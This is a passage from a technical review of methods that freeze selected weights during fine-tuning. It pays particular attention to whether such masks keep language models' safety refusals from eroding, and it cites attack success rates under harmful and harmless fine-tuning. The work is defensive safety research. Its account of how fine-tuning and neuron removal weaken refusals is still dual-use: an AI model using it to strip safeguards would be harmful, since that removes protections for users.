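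*The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) describes a similar variant from 2018 that keeps a single set of Fisher scores for all tasks and updates it with a moving average.

Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, avoid relying on a single point. Their method gives each weight credit for the fall in the loss that its own movement produced during training:

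credit = −(sum over all steps of gradient × change in the weight)

importance = credit / (distance moved² + ξ)

The small constant ξ keeps the result finite for weights that hardly move. Take the loss 2 × (w − 1)² again, and suppose training moves the weight from 0 to 1. The loss falls from 2 to 0, so the credit is 2, the distance is 1 and the importance is 2, ignoring ξ. During the next task, the method adds a penalty of 2 × (w − 1)² for moving the weight, which equals the original loss. Real losses are less regular, and Zenke and colleagues note that noisy gradients usually make the credit too high.

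The credit accumulates at every training step, but the importance score changes only when a task ends. Someone has to record the credit while the model learns the old behaviour. A developer who downloads a finished chat model can't reconstruct how safety training moved its weights, so this score is available only to whoever did that training.

*AIM* (2026), a method for models that answer questions about images, keeps the larger of the old and new Fisher scores for each weight, so scores never fall. This suits a penalty that increases with the score. A mask that protects a fixed number of weights could still stop protecting a weight, because new tasks could give other weights higher scores.

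All these methods add information about new tasks, but none of them remeasures how much an old task depends on each weight after training has changed the weights. Schwarz and colleagues say that the old scores should, strictly, be recomputed at the new weights, but consider this computationally infeasible. However, a developer who wants to protect one behaviour can repeat the scoring at any time with 128 stored requests and refusals.

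Some researchers keep the original scores on purpose. *FisherEdit* (2026), which makes a long series of small corrections to a language model's knowledge, scores the weights once on 1,000 exam questions and reuses those scores throughout. The scores therefore always refer to the original model's behaviour, even if they become less accurate as the edits accumulate.

Updating the scores also doesn't guarantee good retention. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 100 sets of questions and answers in sequence, without access to earlier sets. After plain fine-tuning on all the sets, the model answered 1.2% of all the questions correctly. The mechanisms they tested included Synaptic Intelligence and online elastic weight consolidation, and the best single mechanism reached 8.1%. They reached 34.9%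 by combining an importance penalty, practice examples generated by the earlier model, a constraint on the model's predictions, and a new LoRA adapter for each task. The test is hard, since two of the three datasets contain 10,000 invented associations, but the results suggest that importance penalties do little on their own over long sequences.

### Evolving Parameter Isolation

Lin and colleagues apply the idea of a running score to freezing. Their method, Evolving Parameter Isolation (EPI), works as follows:

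1. Training starts with every score at zero and no weight frozen.
2. At each step, the method computes the gradient g on the current batch of training examples and updates every weight's score: new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × g².
3. Every 500 steps, it rescales the scores within each layer so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
4. It ranks the rescaled scores from all layers in one list and freezes the top 1% until the next update.

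Frozen weights still have gradients, although the mask cancels their updates. Their scores can therefore fall, and a later mask can release them.

In the moving average, a gradient's share of the score halves about every 69 steps, and less than 1% of it remains after 500 steps. Each new mask therefore depends almost entirely on the batches since the previous one. When training moves from mathematics to programming, the mathematics examples contribute almost nothing to the scores one mask update later. Weights that mattered for mathematics then stay frozen only if they also score high on programming.

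Lin and colleagues tested the method on their staged sequence of tasks, using four models with seven to nine billion parameters. The table shows the average scores for LLaMA-3-8B on a ten-point scale.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| All tasks mixed, nothing frozen | 7.32 |
| Static mask | 7.68 |
| Static mask with rescaling by layer | 7.82 |
| Refreshed mask without rescaling | 7.83 |
| Refreshed mask with rescaling (EPI) | 7.98 |

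EPI scored 0.30 higher than the static mask on this model and 0.30 to 0.36 higher on the other three. Rescaling alone raised the static mask's score by 0.14, so refreshing accounts for only about half of the 0.30 lead. The remaining 0.16 is probably not chance, because the standard deviation over three runs was 0.03 to 0.04.

Two features of the experiment make the 0.16 gain from refreshing the mask less certain. The static mask came from one-epoch trial runs on each task, so the two methods differ in how they choose weights as well as when they choose them. A separate comparison also reports 7.71 for ranking unscaled importance scores across the whole model. This appears to be the same set-up as the refreshed mask without rescaling, but the two results differ by 0.12, nearly as much as the gain from refreshing.

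How often EPI updated the mask mattered less. The average was 7.92 with updates every 100 steps, 7.95 with updates every 1,000 and 7.89 with updates every 2,000. Lin and colleagues suggest that very frequent updates make weights near the cutoff move in and out of the mask, while infrequent updates leave the mask out of date as importance changes.

EPI seems to help mainly by letting the model learn more rather than forget less. The final score on school mathematics was 61.8% with EPI and 59.2% with a static mask, after the model lost 5.3% and 6.1% of its initial mathematics performance, respectively. If these figures come from comparable runs, the initial scores were about 65.3% and 63.0%, so roughly four fifths of EPI's final lead existed before any later task could cause forgetting.

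Results with larger masks also suggest that releasing weights leaves more room for learning. On UltraChat, a dialogue dataset that came late in training, the two methods scored 8.6 and 8.3 with 1% masks. With 5% masks, EPI scored 8.2 and the static mask scored 7.6.

### What the changing masks measure

Lin and colleagues also tracked how much the mask changed from its initial version on LLaMA-3-8B. The initial mask is presumably the one from step 500, since nothing is frozen before then. The last column converts the IoU for masks of equal size.

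| Training completed | IoU with the initial mask | Share of the initial mask replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.783 | 12% |
| 50% | 0.621 | 23% |
| 75% | 0.514 | 32% |
| 100% | 0.447 | 38% |

The initial and later masks have an overlap (intersection over union) of 44.7%. Because the masks are the same size, they share 62% of their weights, so training replaces about 38% of the initially protected weights, not more than half as the paper states. This is still a large change, but two random 1% masks would have an overlap of only 0.5%.

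Sampling noise probably explains little of the decline. Two masks computed from different batches at the same point in training would also differ, though Lin and colleagues don't report by how much. But if this noise stayed about constant, it would lower every overlap in the table by a similar amount, so it could explain at most the 12% replaced in the first quarter of training, not the steady fall afterwards.

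A change of task is a more serious alternative explanation. EPI scores parameters on the task the model is currently learning, so switching from mathematics to programming would change the mask even if the weights had not changed. Lin and colleagues found that masks for different tasks overlapped by 0.31 between mathematics and programming, 0.42 between mathematics and logic, and 0.28 between programming and logic. The final overlap of 0.447 is not far above these values. They also report that the mask reorganised immediately after each change of task. Training on one task throughout, or rescoring one fixed set of examples, would separate the effect of new data from the effect of changes in the weights.

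The mask changed fastest near the output. The average flip rate, a measure of how often weights entered or left the mask, rose from 12.3% in layers 1 to 8 to 21.7% in layers 9 to 16, 33.5% in layers 17 to 24 and 41.2% in layers 25 to 32. Lin and colleagues attribute this to upper layers handling task-specific reasoning and lower layers handling more general features of language. That explanation is also consistent with the mask following the current task.

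None of this is direct evidence about refusals. If the training data contain only mathematics, a weight used only for refusing has a very small gradient and a low EPI score, so EPI leaves it free to change. Plain gradient descent would hardly move such a weight, but Lin and colleagues use AdamW, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. A weight with tiny gradients can therefore move about as far as one with large gradients. EPI could then shift learning from the weights that mathematics depends on to those that only refusals depend on.

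Lin and colleagues tested whether their scores reflect how much weights matter to old tasks. At three stages of training, they added small random noise to a sample of weights and measured how much the loss on an old task changed. The rank correlation between this change and the EPI score was 0.68 to 0.71. That is substantial for a score computed on other data, but a correlation over all weights is weak evidence of agreement on the top 1%. If the logarithms of both quantities are normally distributed, a 1% EPI mask would share only about a quarter of its weights with a mask chosen by the measured effect on the old task. The noise test is imprecise, so the real agreement may be better. The old task was also one of the model's other training tasks, which probably has more in common with the new task than refusals do.

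### Rescoring old abilities

Aguilar measured something closer to what a developer needs by computing new scores for the old abilities at the current weights while the models learned invented facts. The masks again contained 35.2% of each feed-forward matrix, so the overlap expected by chance is 0.21. The table shows how the masks had changed after the first 40 epochs (passes through the training data).

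| Score | Model | IoU with the original mask | Share of the mask replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Fisher | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.47 | 36% |
| Empirical Fisher | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.55 | 29% |
| Drift-value | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.75 | 15% |
| Drift-value | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.76 | 14% |

Parameters' importance for old abilities therefore changes even when the new training data is unrelated to those abilities. On Qwen3-1.7B, 40 epochs of training replaced more of each mask than a new set of calibration prompts did. The new prompts had replaced 18% of the Fisher mask and 6% of the drift-value mask.

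Smaller masks would probably change more. Under the normal model used for earlier estimates, the Fisher overlaps correspond to an IoU of about 0.13 to 0.20 between 1% masks, and the drift-value overlaps correspond to roughly 0.5. These figures are extrapolated from a stress test that used ten times the learning rate of Lin and colleagues, so gentler training might change the masks much less.

Forgetting may explain part of the Fisher score's larger change. The score includes the square of the average gradient on the old text, and that average is close to zero at the start but not after the model has lost old abilities. The drift-value contains no loss gradients, so lost ability affects it only through changes in the model's internal activity.

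Both rankings became steadier later in training. Aguilar compared each new mask with the one it replaced, and the overlaps were higher at epochs 80 and 120 than at epoch 40. Perhaps the weights moved less once the model had learned most of the facts. But small changes can add up, and comparisons with the previous mask don't show how much the last mask differed from the original.

### When refreshing helped

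A mask can change a lot without protecting the model any better. Aguilar tested this by extending training to 160 epochs and comparing refreshed masks with static ones. Aguilar measured retention as accuracy on the worst of three tests of old abilities, and counted a difference as resolved only if it exceeded both 0.031 and twice its standard error.

| Model | Score | New mask every | Gain in retention over a static mask | Standard error | Resolved |
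|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Fisher | 20 epochs | 0.041 | 0.006 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Fisher | 40 epochs | 0.026 | 0.005 | No |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Drift-value | 40 epochs | 0.003 | 0.004 | No |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Fisher | 20 epochs | 0.013 | 0.005 | No |

An "unresolved" result can still include an effect. The gains of 0.026 and 0.013 are about five and three standard errors above zero, so refreshing the Fisher mask probably helped in both cases, but by less than the minimum that Aguilar treats as meaningful. The drift-value shows no sign of a benefit.

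The one clear gain from refreshing the mask only brought Fisher level with a simpler method. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Fisher retained 0.441 with a new mask every 20 epochs, while a single drift-value mask computed before training retained 0.443. Refreshing the Fisher mask also requires repeated backward passes, whereas the drift-value mask needs one forward pass. Neither mask prevented a large drop from the untrained model's 0.642.

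The static masks show the same pattern. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the drift-value mask's lead over the Fisher mask grew from 0.002 after 40 epochs to 0.010 after 80 and 0.043 after 160, which is consistent with the Fisher mask going out of date faster. But on Qwen3-1.7B, where the Fisher mask also changed about twice as much as the drift-value mask, the difference was unresolved at every training length. Two other models also showed no resolved difference after 160 epochs. How much a ranking changes is therefore a poor guide to how much refreshing will help.

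One reason may be that a mask is meant to limit the damage between the start and the end of training. Changing a weight that mattered a lot at the start could have caused damage early on, even if a later score ranks that weight low. A refreshed mask that releases the weight gives the model more room to learn, but no longer guarantees that the weight will keep its original value.

### Refreshing a mask on a damaged model

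*NeuronGuard* (2026) repeatedly rescores neurons for their importance to refusals, the behaviour that developers want to protect. It periodically trains simple classifiers on small sets of harmful and harmless questions to find the neurons that currently dominate refusals, because a set of neurons chosen at the start "quickly becomes stale". It then suppresses those neurons during training so that the model learns to refuse using a wider range of neurons. This shows that rescoring during training is practical, but *NeuronGuard* doesn't test whether freezing the updated set of neurons would preserve refusals.

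*Addition by Subtraction* (2026), a related defence, finds safety neurons before fine-tuning and gradually removes them as the rest of the model trains. The resulting models resisted attacks that remove neurons, even though the method didn't search for new safety neurons after fine-tuning. Like *NeuronGuard*, it aims to make refusals depend less on a few neurons, so the result doesn't show that a static frozen mask would work equally well.

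Freezing creates another problem, because a refreshed mask fixes weights at their current values. Suppose the imaginary weight of 0.03 starts in the mask, but its score drops just below the cutoff at step 500. Training then moves the weight to 0.034 by step 1,000, when it scores high again and re-enters the mask. The mask now holds it at 0.034, so if the change weakened refusals, freezing preserves the damage.

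The calibration answers can also change as the model is trained. Wei and colleagues scored weights on refusals written by the model itself. If a developer generated new answers after the model's refusals had weakened, the model might give harmful answers instead, and the new mask would then protect the weights that produce them. Storing the original refusals and reusing them avoids this.

Even with the original refusals, the scores would shift towards requests that the model has begun to answer. In the earlier two-answer example, a weight's empirical Fisher score was proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability of refusing. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.6 on one request, that request's contribution rises 1,600-fold. It would dominate the average, and requests that the model still refuses reliably would contribute almost nothing. Such a mask might slow further damage on the weakened request,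 but it could leave refusals of other requests unprotected.

Scores based on activity could fail in the opposite way. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) identified safety neurons in the original models and tracked them through 600 steps of harmful fine-tuning. Activity weakened across many of them as the models became more willing to comply. Ranking neurons by activity again during training could therefore drop some of these neurons just when they need protection, and further training could weaken them more. The paper also concludes that a fixed set of neurons does not fully control refusals, so keeping the original list may not fully protect refusals either.

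Developers could reduce these risks by keeping the original mask and only adding weights to it. As the mask grew, fewer weights would be free to learn the new task, but those in the original mask would not change. Developers could also restore a weight's original value whenever it re-enters the mask, although that value may no longer suit the weights around it. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Aguilar tested either option or measured refusals. A developer should test the model on harmful requests before each refresh. If refusals have declined, returning to the last checkpoint that passed is safer than computing a new mask from the damaged model.

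## Whether freezing the selected parameters preserves the behaviour

Freezing the right parameters could still fail to protect a behaviour, because the rest of the model keeps changing during fine-tuning. Researchers who froze the parameters selected as important for safety and then fine-tuned the model have reached opposite conclusions about whether this works. Some of the experiments also lack a control run that freezes the same number of randomly chosen parameters, so it is hard to tell whether a good result comes from the choice of parameters or from training fewer of them.

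### Conflicting results on refusals

Wei and colleagues found that freezing safety-critical weights stopped fine-tuning from undoing a model's refusals only when the training was light. Yi and colleagues cite that result as a reason to repair the model after training instead. But as Li and colleagues point out, in the studies that introduced SafeNeuron and SafeLayer, freezing safety neurons or safety layers preserved refusals while the model learned its new task.

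Li and Kim also report that freezing the selected parameters preserves the behaviour. They score each unit (a neuron or an attention channel) by how much its activity varies across examples, multiplied by the squared length of its outgoing weights. They compute one score on refusals and another on ordinary instructions. They call units that rank much higher on refusals "exclusive safety units", and these made up 1.3% of the units in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Removing them raised the average attack success rate from 10% to 66%. About 71% of the units, which they call "complex units", mattered for both kinds of text.

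They then froze the exclusive safety units and the top 6% of complex units, together about 7.5% of all units, and fine-tuned the model on Alpaca or Dolly, two datasets of ordinary instructions. In a second version, they froze all the complex units as well. The table shows how often GPT-4 gave the model's answers to harmful requests the worst of five grades.

| Model and new data | Before training | Nothing frozen | 7.5% frozen | All safety and complex units frozen |
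|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 0.3% | 18.8% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 3.0% | 23.0% | 19.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 3.0% | 37.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |

Freezing the selected units only partly preserved the behaviour. On Llama 2, freezing 7.5% of the units prevented 56% of the damage from Alpaca and 44% from Dolly. On Llama 3 it prevented 18% and 26%, but Li and Kim also froze the first 12 layers of that model to save computing, which makes the two models hard to compare. Freezing all the complex units in Llama 2, about 72% of the model's units, still left the rate at 4.5% or 9.0%.

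Li and Kim trained the partly frozen models for twice as many epochs, so that these models fitted the new data at least as well as the fully trained ones. The lower rates therefore can't be due to the partly frozen models having learned less.

However, in at least some of the runs with the 7.5% mask, the mask did not provide all of the protection, because the model first trained for an epoch with all the complex units frozen too. Li and Kim also compared their selection only with LoRA and two other methods that leave the original weights unchanged and train added parts, not with a random 7.5% of the units. All three methods made the model more harmful than full fine-tuning did, and Li and Kim conclude that their own success came from choosing the right units. This is weak evidence about the choice, because a method that adds trainable parts differs from a random mask in many ways.

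### Training only the lowest-scoring weights

The best evidence that the choice matters for refusals comes from Safety Preserving Adaptation, because Qi and colleagues included a random control. They ranked the weights by Expected Safety Impact, trained the lowest-scoring 10% and froze the other 90%. In the control they also trained 10% of the weights, but chose them at random. The new data were harmless: news articles to sort by topic (AGNews), medical questions, and school mathematics. These are the attack success rates on HarmBench for the Llama 3 8B chat model:

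| New task | Before training | Random 10% trained | Lowest-scoring 10% trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 15.0% | 25.4% | 15.8% |
| Medical questions | 15.0% | 24.1% | 16.1% |
| School mathematics | 15.0% | 26.1% | 15.6% |

Two Qwen models showed the same pattern. Across all nine combinations of model and task, attack success rose by 8.8 to 11.4 points with random selection and by 0.1 to 1.1 points with the lowest-scoring weights. The gap was wider on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, where attack success rose by 15.3 to 17.8 points with random selection and by 1.7 to 2.0 points with the lowest-scoring weights.

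These differences are too large and too consistent to be sampling error. They also didn't come with worse performance on the new task. On Llama 3, accuracy on news topics was 90.5% with the lowest-scoring weights and 89.8% with random ones.

Both versions froze 90% of the weights, so the amount of freezing can't explain the difference. Freezing that many weights doesn't by itself preserve the behaviour, since the control still lost about ten points of safety. Qi and colleagues don't report a run with nothing frozen, so it isn't clear whether freezing a random 90% helped at all.

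The experiment does not test whether freezing a small set of top-ranked weights is enough to preserve refusals. In a model with eight billion weights, the top 1% contains 80 million. A random 10% of the model includes about eight million of those and 792 million lower-ranked weights. Training the lowest-scoring 10% avoids both the top-ranked and middle-ranked weights, so the damage in the random control could have come from either group or both. A researcher could test this by training a random 10% drawn only from outside the top 1%. If refusals survived, freezing the top 1% would be enough.

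The random control also draws evenly from the whole model, while the lowest-scoring weights may be concentrated in certain layers or types of matrix. If so, part of the benefit might come from which matrices are trained, and ranking individual weights within them might add little. A control that trained randomly chosen weights, with the same number in each matrix as the low-scoring selection, would separate the two effects.

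Another baseline trained parameters that a neuron-based method had marked as related to safety but not to general ability. In all nine combinations, attack success was 1.1 to 1.5 points lower than with random selection. If the method had found the parameters that refusals depend on, training them on an unrelated task should have made attacks succeed more often than training random ones did. Either that method and Expected Safety Impact identify different parameters as important, or parameters can be important for refusals without being the ones through which harmless training weakens safety.

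The random control suggests that the damage is spread widely. Training a random tenth of the weights on news articles clearly weakened refusals, even though such a sample has no special connection to safety and the articles contain no harmful requests to answer. The damage increased as Qi and colleagues trained a larger random share. It can also build up over time, as it did between 100 and 5,000 harmless examples in Guo and colleagues' LoRA experiments. Both results are consistent with the idea that harmless fine-tuning moves many weights slightly, and that enough of those movements happen to make the model less safe. If so, a mask that freezes only a few weights would leave most of the movement in place.

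### Why a frozen neuron can compute something new

Freezing a neuron fixes its weights but not its inputs. Suppose a neuron has two incoming weights, 0.5 and −0.3, and a certain request gives it the inputs 2 and 1. Its weighted sum is 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.7. Fine-tuning then changes earlier layers, and the same request now produces the inputs 1.6 and 1.4. With the same weights, the sum falls by almost half, to 0.5 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.38.

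In a transformer, it is very hard to keep the inputs to frozen neurons from changing during fine-tuning. Every attention and feed-forward block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and each block takes the whole total as its input. A change in any earlier block can therefore affect the input to every later neuron, frozen or not.

Li and Kim's comparison with prefix tuning is an extreme example, because prefix tuning freezes all the original weights and trains only extra vectors that each layer uses along with the text. After training on Dolly, 26.5% of the model's answers to harmful requests received the worst grade, compared with 18.8% after full fine-tuning and 0.3% before training. Freezing every original weight therefore doesn't guarantee refusals if added parameters can change the inputs to those weights.

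Aguilar tested the effect of changing the inputs to frozen neurons in VGG-8, a small image classifier. The network had learned to recognise everyday objects, and Aguilar retrained it to read house numbers while freezing 40% or 70% of its neurons. Aguilar chose which neurons to freeze at random, with an existing method called DEFT, or with removal-value, Aguilar's score for whole neurons. In half of the runs, Aguilar also removed every connection from a trainable neuron to a frozen one. Connections from frozen neurons to trainable ones stayed, so the new task could still use the old features. The table shows accuracy on the old task, averaged over 20 runs. Guessing among the 20 classes would give about 5%.

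| Neurons frozen | Selection | Incoming paths open | Incoming paths cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Random | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| 40% | DEFT | 6.2% | 13.9% |
| 40% | Removal-value | 6.7% | 18.5% |
| 70% | Random | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| 70% | DEFT | 5.1% | 52.1% |
| 70% | Removal-value | 5.6% | 57.3% |

With the paths open, the network forgot almost everything even when Aguilar froze 70% of its neurons. Careful selection did no better than random choice until the paths were cut, after which it made a very large difference. All versions reached 80% to 82% on the new task, so those that forgot less still learned it about as well as the others.

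Cutting the paths helped little when the frozen neurons were chosen at random, because a random 70% of the neurons loses many of its important inputs and stops working. A well-chosen 70% contains most of the neurons that supply one another's inputs, so it can work almost alone. The score is useful here because it finds a part of the network that still works when isolated, which is a different task from finding weights that must not change.

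Lowering the learning rate without freezing anything worked better than any of the 40% selections. With the learning rate cut to one twentieth, the network kept 32.6% accuracy on the old task and reached 81% on the new one. Any study of freezing should include this comparison, since a developer can lower the learning rate without computing a mask.

### Separating the gain from freezing and the gain from choosing

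Aguilar's language-model experiments leave the paths open, as any ordinary transformer does, but selecting which parameters to freeze still helped. The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B after it learned the invented facts. Retention, again measured on the worst of three old tasks, was 0.577 before training. Every mask below the second row freezes all the attention weights and about 35.2% of the feed-forward weights.

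| Frozen parameters | Retention | Gain over the random mask |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.263 | |
| Attention only | 0.356 | |
| Attention and a random mask | 0.426 | |
| Attention and a RIA mask | 0.429 | 0.003 |
| Attention and a Wanda mask | 0.458 | 0.032 |
| Attention and whole columns (SSU) | 0.487 | 0.061 |
| Attention and a drift-value mask | 0.502 | 0.076 |
| Attention and a Fisher mask | 0.511 | 0.085 |

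RIA is a pruning score that compares each weight with the others in its row and column. SSU is a published method that freezes every weight applied to a chosen input feature. The model learned about 99% of the facts in every case, so none of the masks preserved behaviour by preventing the model from learning the new task.

Comparison with the random mask separates the effect of the importance score from the effect of freezing weights in general. With the drift-value mask, retention was 0.239 higher than with nothing frozen. Freezing attention contributed 0.093 of this, freezing a random 35.2% of the feed-forward weights added 0.070, and using drift-value to choose those weights added 0.076. The importance score therefore accounted for about a third of the benefit with drift-value, and about a sixth with Wanda. If the Wanda mask had been compared only with full fine-tuning, the whole gain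 of 0.195 would have been attributed to the score, six times its real contribution.

The two pruning scores, RIA and Wanda, gave the smallest gains over random selection. This supports the earlier argument against using pruning scores to choose which weights to freeze.

Part of the gain from freezing attention may come simply from freezing more parameters, since no control froze an equal number of random weights elsewhere. In a related test, freezing a random half of the attention groups gave 47% of the benefit of freezing them all, as expected if no group mattered more than the others. Aguilar also tried freezing the more active half of the groups, which did no better than freezing a random half.

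Choosing well can partly replace freezing more. Aguilar repeated the test with masks of three sizes:

| Feed-forward weights frozen | Random mask | Drift-value mask | Gain from choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.388 | 0.474 | 0.086 |
| 35.2% | 0.423 | 0.500 | 0.077 |
| 50% | 0.471 | 0.518 | 0.047 |

A random mask had to cover half of the weights to match a drift-value mask that covered a fifth. Choosing which weights to freeze helps less when the mask is large, because a random half already contains many of the important weights.

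Half fine-tuning freezes about half of the model, in whole matrices chosen at random. Aguilar's adapted version, which also froze all the attention weights, retained 0.474, while a random mask of single weights retained 0.471. A drift-value mask of the same total size retained 0.518. Grouping the frozen weights into whole matrices therefore made no visible difference, but selecting them by drift value improved retention. Half fine-tuning is still a useful baseline because it needs no calibration data and no ranking that could be unstable.

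### When choosing well can help

Aguilar gives a simple estimate of how much selection should add:

gain over a random mask = scale × (q − f)

Here f is the fraction of weights in the mask, q is the fraction of the total score that those weights hold, and the scale comes from training runs. If all weights scored the same, q would equal f and choosing weights by score would achieve nothing. The top 35.2% of feed-forward weights held about 88% of the total drift-value, so q − f was 0.53. The estimated gain was between 0.066 and 0.089, and the measured gain was 0.077. For attention heads, the top half held only 61% of the total, so q − f was 0.11, which explains why selecting among them had no measurable effect.

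The estimate is for drift-value, and nobody seems to have published the same comparison for a safety score. Developers could calculate q for their own score before training. If q were close to f, the ranking would hardly distinguish between weights, so its stability would also matter little.

Another of Aguilar's controls comes close to testing whether a small top-ranked set is enough. Aguilar froze the top 5% of weights by drift-value and filled the rest of the mask at random. On Qwen3-1.7B, this mask retained 0.032 less than the full drift-value mask. The top 5% therefore accounted for about 0.044 of the 0.076 gained by selecting weights by drift-value instead of at random, and the lower-ranked weights accounted for the rest.

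In a vision transformer that learned to recognise three-dimensional shapes, protecting the top 5% of weights and filling the rest of the mask at random gave about 38% of the full drift-value mask's gain over a random mask. Accuracy on the old image task was 0.190 with the random mask, 0.286 with the top 5% and random filling, and 0.446 with the full mask. The highest-ranked weights matter most in both models, but protecting them alone loses much of the benefit.

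Freezing whole neurons worked less well than freezing single weights. In most of Aguilar's language-model comparisons, freezing neurons selected by removal value protected old abilities no better than freezing random ones. On Qwen3-1.7B at half the usual learning rate, for example, retention was 0.448 when the selected 40% of neurons were frozen and 0.442 when a random 40% were. Li and Kim, by contrast, claim that neurons are the right level for protecting safety. Both could be right, since the two studies used different scores and measured different behaviours, but Li and Kim would need a random control to show that their choice of neurons mattered.

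### Why the safety results may conflict

The experiments differ in nearly every respect that could affect the outcome.

| Study | Frozen | New data | Learning rate | Random selection of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Kim | 7.5% of units, or about 72% in Llama 2 | All of Alpaca (52,000 examples), or Dolly | Not stated | No |
| Qi and colleagues | 90% of weights | 2,000 to 4,000 task examples | 0.00002 | Yes |
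| Aguilar | Attention and 35.2% of feed-forward weights | 150 invented facts, 40 epochs | 0.0001 | Yes, matched in each matrix |

One explanation is that a mask prevents a certain proportion of the damage. Aguilar compared L, the ability lost with attention frozen, with the amount an additional mask recovered. A random mask recovered roughly f × L, where f is the fraction of parameters masked, and choosing the parameters by drift-value recovered about another third of L. Together, the two gains were between 51% and 76% of L in ten of the eleven settings with a 35.2% mask. In the mildest setting, where L was only 0.04, the mask recovered all of it.

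If refusals behave in the same way, the same mask could seem to succeed in one study and fail in another. Suppose a mask prevents 70% of the damage. If fine-tuning alone would have raised attack success by 3 points, it rises by 0.9 points with the mask, and a researcher would probably report that safety was preserved. If fine-tuning alone would have raised it by 60 points, it still rises by 18 points, and the mask would appear to have failed. The contrast between light and heavy training in Wei and colleagues' work and in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* fits this explanation.

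Learning rate affects how severe the training is. Halving it on Qwen3-1.7B reduced the loss that remained after freezing attention from 0.221 to 0.088, and reduced the gain from choosing the weights well from 0.077 to 0.028. Number formats can have a similar effect, because rounding can discard small updates and so freeze some weights without a mask. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the drift-value method retained 0.625 with ordinary rounding but 0.524 with a form of rounding that preserves small updates on average. This difference of 0.101 is larger than the 0.078 gained by choosing the weights well, so two studies could disagree about a mask partly because their software rounds differently.

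Whether freezing works should also depend on the content of the new data. Harmless examples weaken refusals as a side effect, and the training loss doesn't reward the model for getting around frozen weights. Harmful examples directly reward the model for answering harmful requests, so training will change whichever unfrozen weights can help produce an answer. This could create the new pathways that Wei and colleagues suspect.

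Li and Kim say the earlier method failed after only 50 examples from Alpaca, so harmful data can't be the whole explanation. Their own mask gave partial protection through the entire dataset. They attribute the difference partly to freezing whole neurons instead of scattered weights.

Concentrating a mask in complete neurons could plausibly help. In the imaginary row of 4,000 weights, a 1% mask freezes 40. If the inputs are about equally large and each free weight moves by a similar amount in a random direction, freezing those 40 reduces the expected squared change in the row's output by only 1%. The reduction would be larger if the 40 weights multiplied the largest inputs. If every weight in the row is frozen, the row's output can change only when its inputs change. But Aguilar's whole-neuron masks retained less than expected from the share of the drift-value they contained, so this concentration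 isn't always an advantage.

Repairing the model after training can also leave some of the damage. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on 1,000 examples, 5% of them harmful, after which 56.6% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. Transplanting safety neurons from a reference model with exaggerated safety behaviour reduced this to 20.4% without lowering accuracy on the new task. Because of that exaggeration, the transplanted neurons may be more effective than neurons frozen at their original values, yet a fifth of the answers were still unsafe. This is consistent with the rest of the model having changed around them.

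## Whether a more stable selection protects better

Only one experiment seems to have tested directly whether more repeatable masks protect better, and it found almost no difference. Aguilar trained Qwen3-1.7B on the invented facts with masks computed from different amounts of text, using three draws of text and nine training seeds. Going from 8 to 512 blocks of text made the masks much more repeatable, but retention rose only from 0.4994 to 0.5017 with the drift-value and from 0.5102 to 0.5120 with Fisher. These increases are 2% to 3% of each score's gain over a random mask, and the direction of the change varied between draws of text.

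Comparing the two scores also gives little sign that a more stable selection protects better. Fisher masks were less repeatable, yet after 40 epochs the retention of the two scores differed by no more than 0.017 on any of six models. Masks from random tokens were more repeatable than masks from Wikipedia, but with Fisher they retained slightly less. That difference is below Aguilar's threshold for a clear result but almost six standard errors from zero. The standard error is probably too small, because the runs reused the same seeds. With Fisher, the more stable random-token masks may therefore have protected slightly worse.

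### Interchangeable masks or an insensitive test

Retention may have stayed level because many different masks protect equally well, or because the experiment was too imprecise to detect a real difference. Aguilar's figures allow a rough check of both explanations.

Calibration noise mostly swaps weights near the cutoff, and when the mask covers the top 35.2% of feed-forward weights, those near the cutoff hold little of the total drift-value. The top 20% of weights held 78.7% of it and the top 35.2% held 88.4%, so the weights ranked between those two points held only 9.7%. With eight blocks of calibration text, drawing a new sample replaced about a fifth of the mask, or 7% of all feed-forward weights. If the replaced weights were typical of those ranked between 20% and 35.2%, they held about 4.5% of the total drift-value.

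Aguilar's estimate of the gain from selection, scale × (q − f), converts this share into retention. The scale is about 0.145 here, so losing the whole 4.5% would lower retention by less than 0.007. The expected loss is smaller, because the weights that enter the mask also hold some drift-value.

The experiment couldn't reliably detect a loss this small. Aguilar's comparison of Wikipedia with random tokens pooled 108 pairs of runs and had a standard error of about 0.002. A comparison of two calibration sizes has only 27 pairs, so its standard error would be about 0.004 if its results vary as much. The more stable drift-value masks could therefore have improved retention by as much as 0.011 without a clear effect showing up in the results. That is about a seventh of the gain from choosing weights by drift-value instead of at random, so a large benefit from stability is unlikely in this setting.

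Another control shows that the experiment can detect a more seriously wrong mask. Keeping the top 5% of weights and filling the rest of the mask at random lowered retention by 0.0317, and retention fell in all nine seeds. This mask shares only about 41% of its weights with the full drift-value mask. Random filling also brings in many weights from the bottom of the ranking, while calibration noise mostly swaps weights near the cutoff. Masks that differ near the cutoff therefore seem interchangeable, but two masks with low overlap can still protect very differently.

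A pruning result from *PATCH* (2025) fits this account. The method learns masks that mark which weights to remove from small language models, and masks learned on two different text collections gave accuracies within about 0.6% of each other. However, it is hard to judge how sensitive accuracy is to differences between masks without knowing how much these masks differed.

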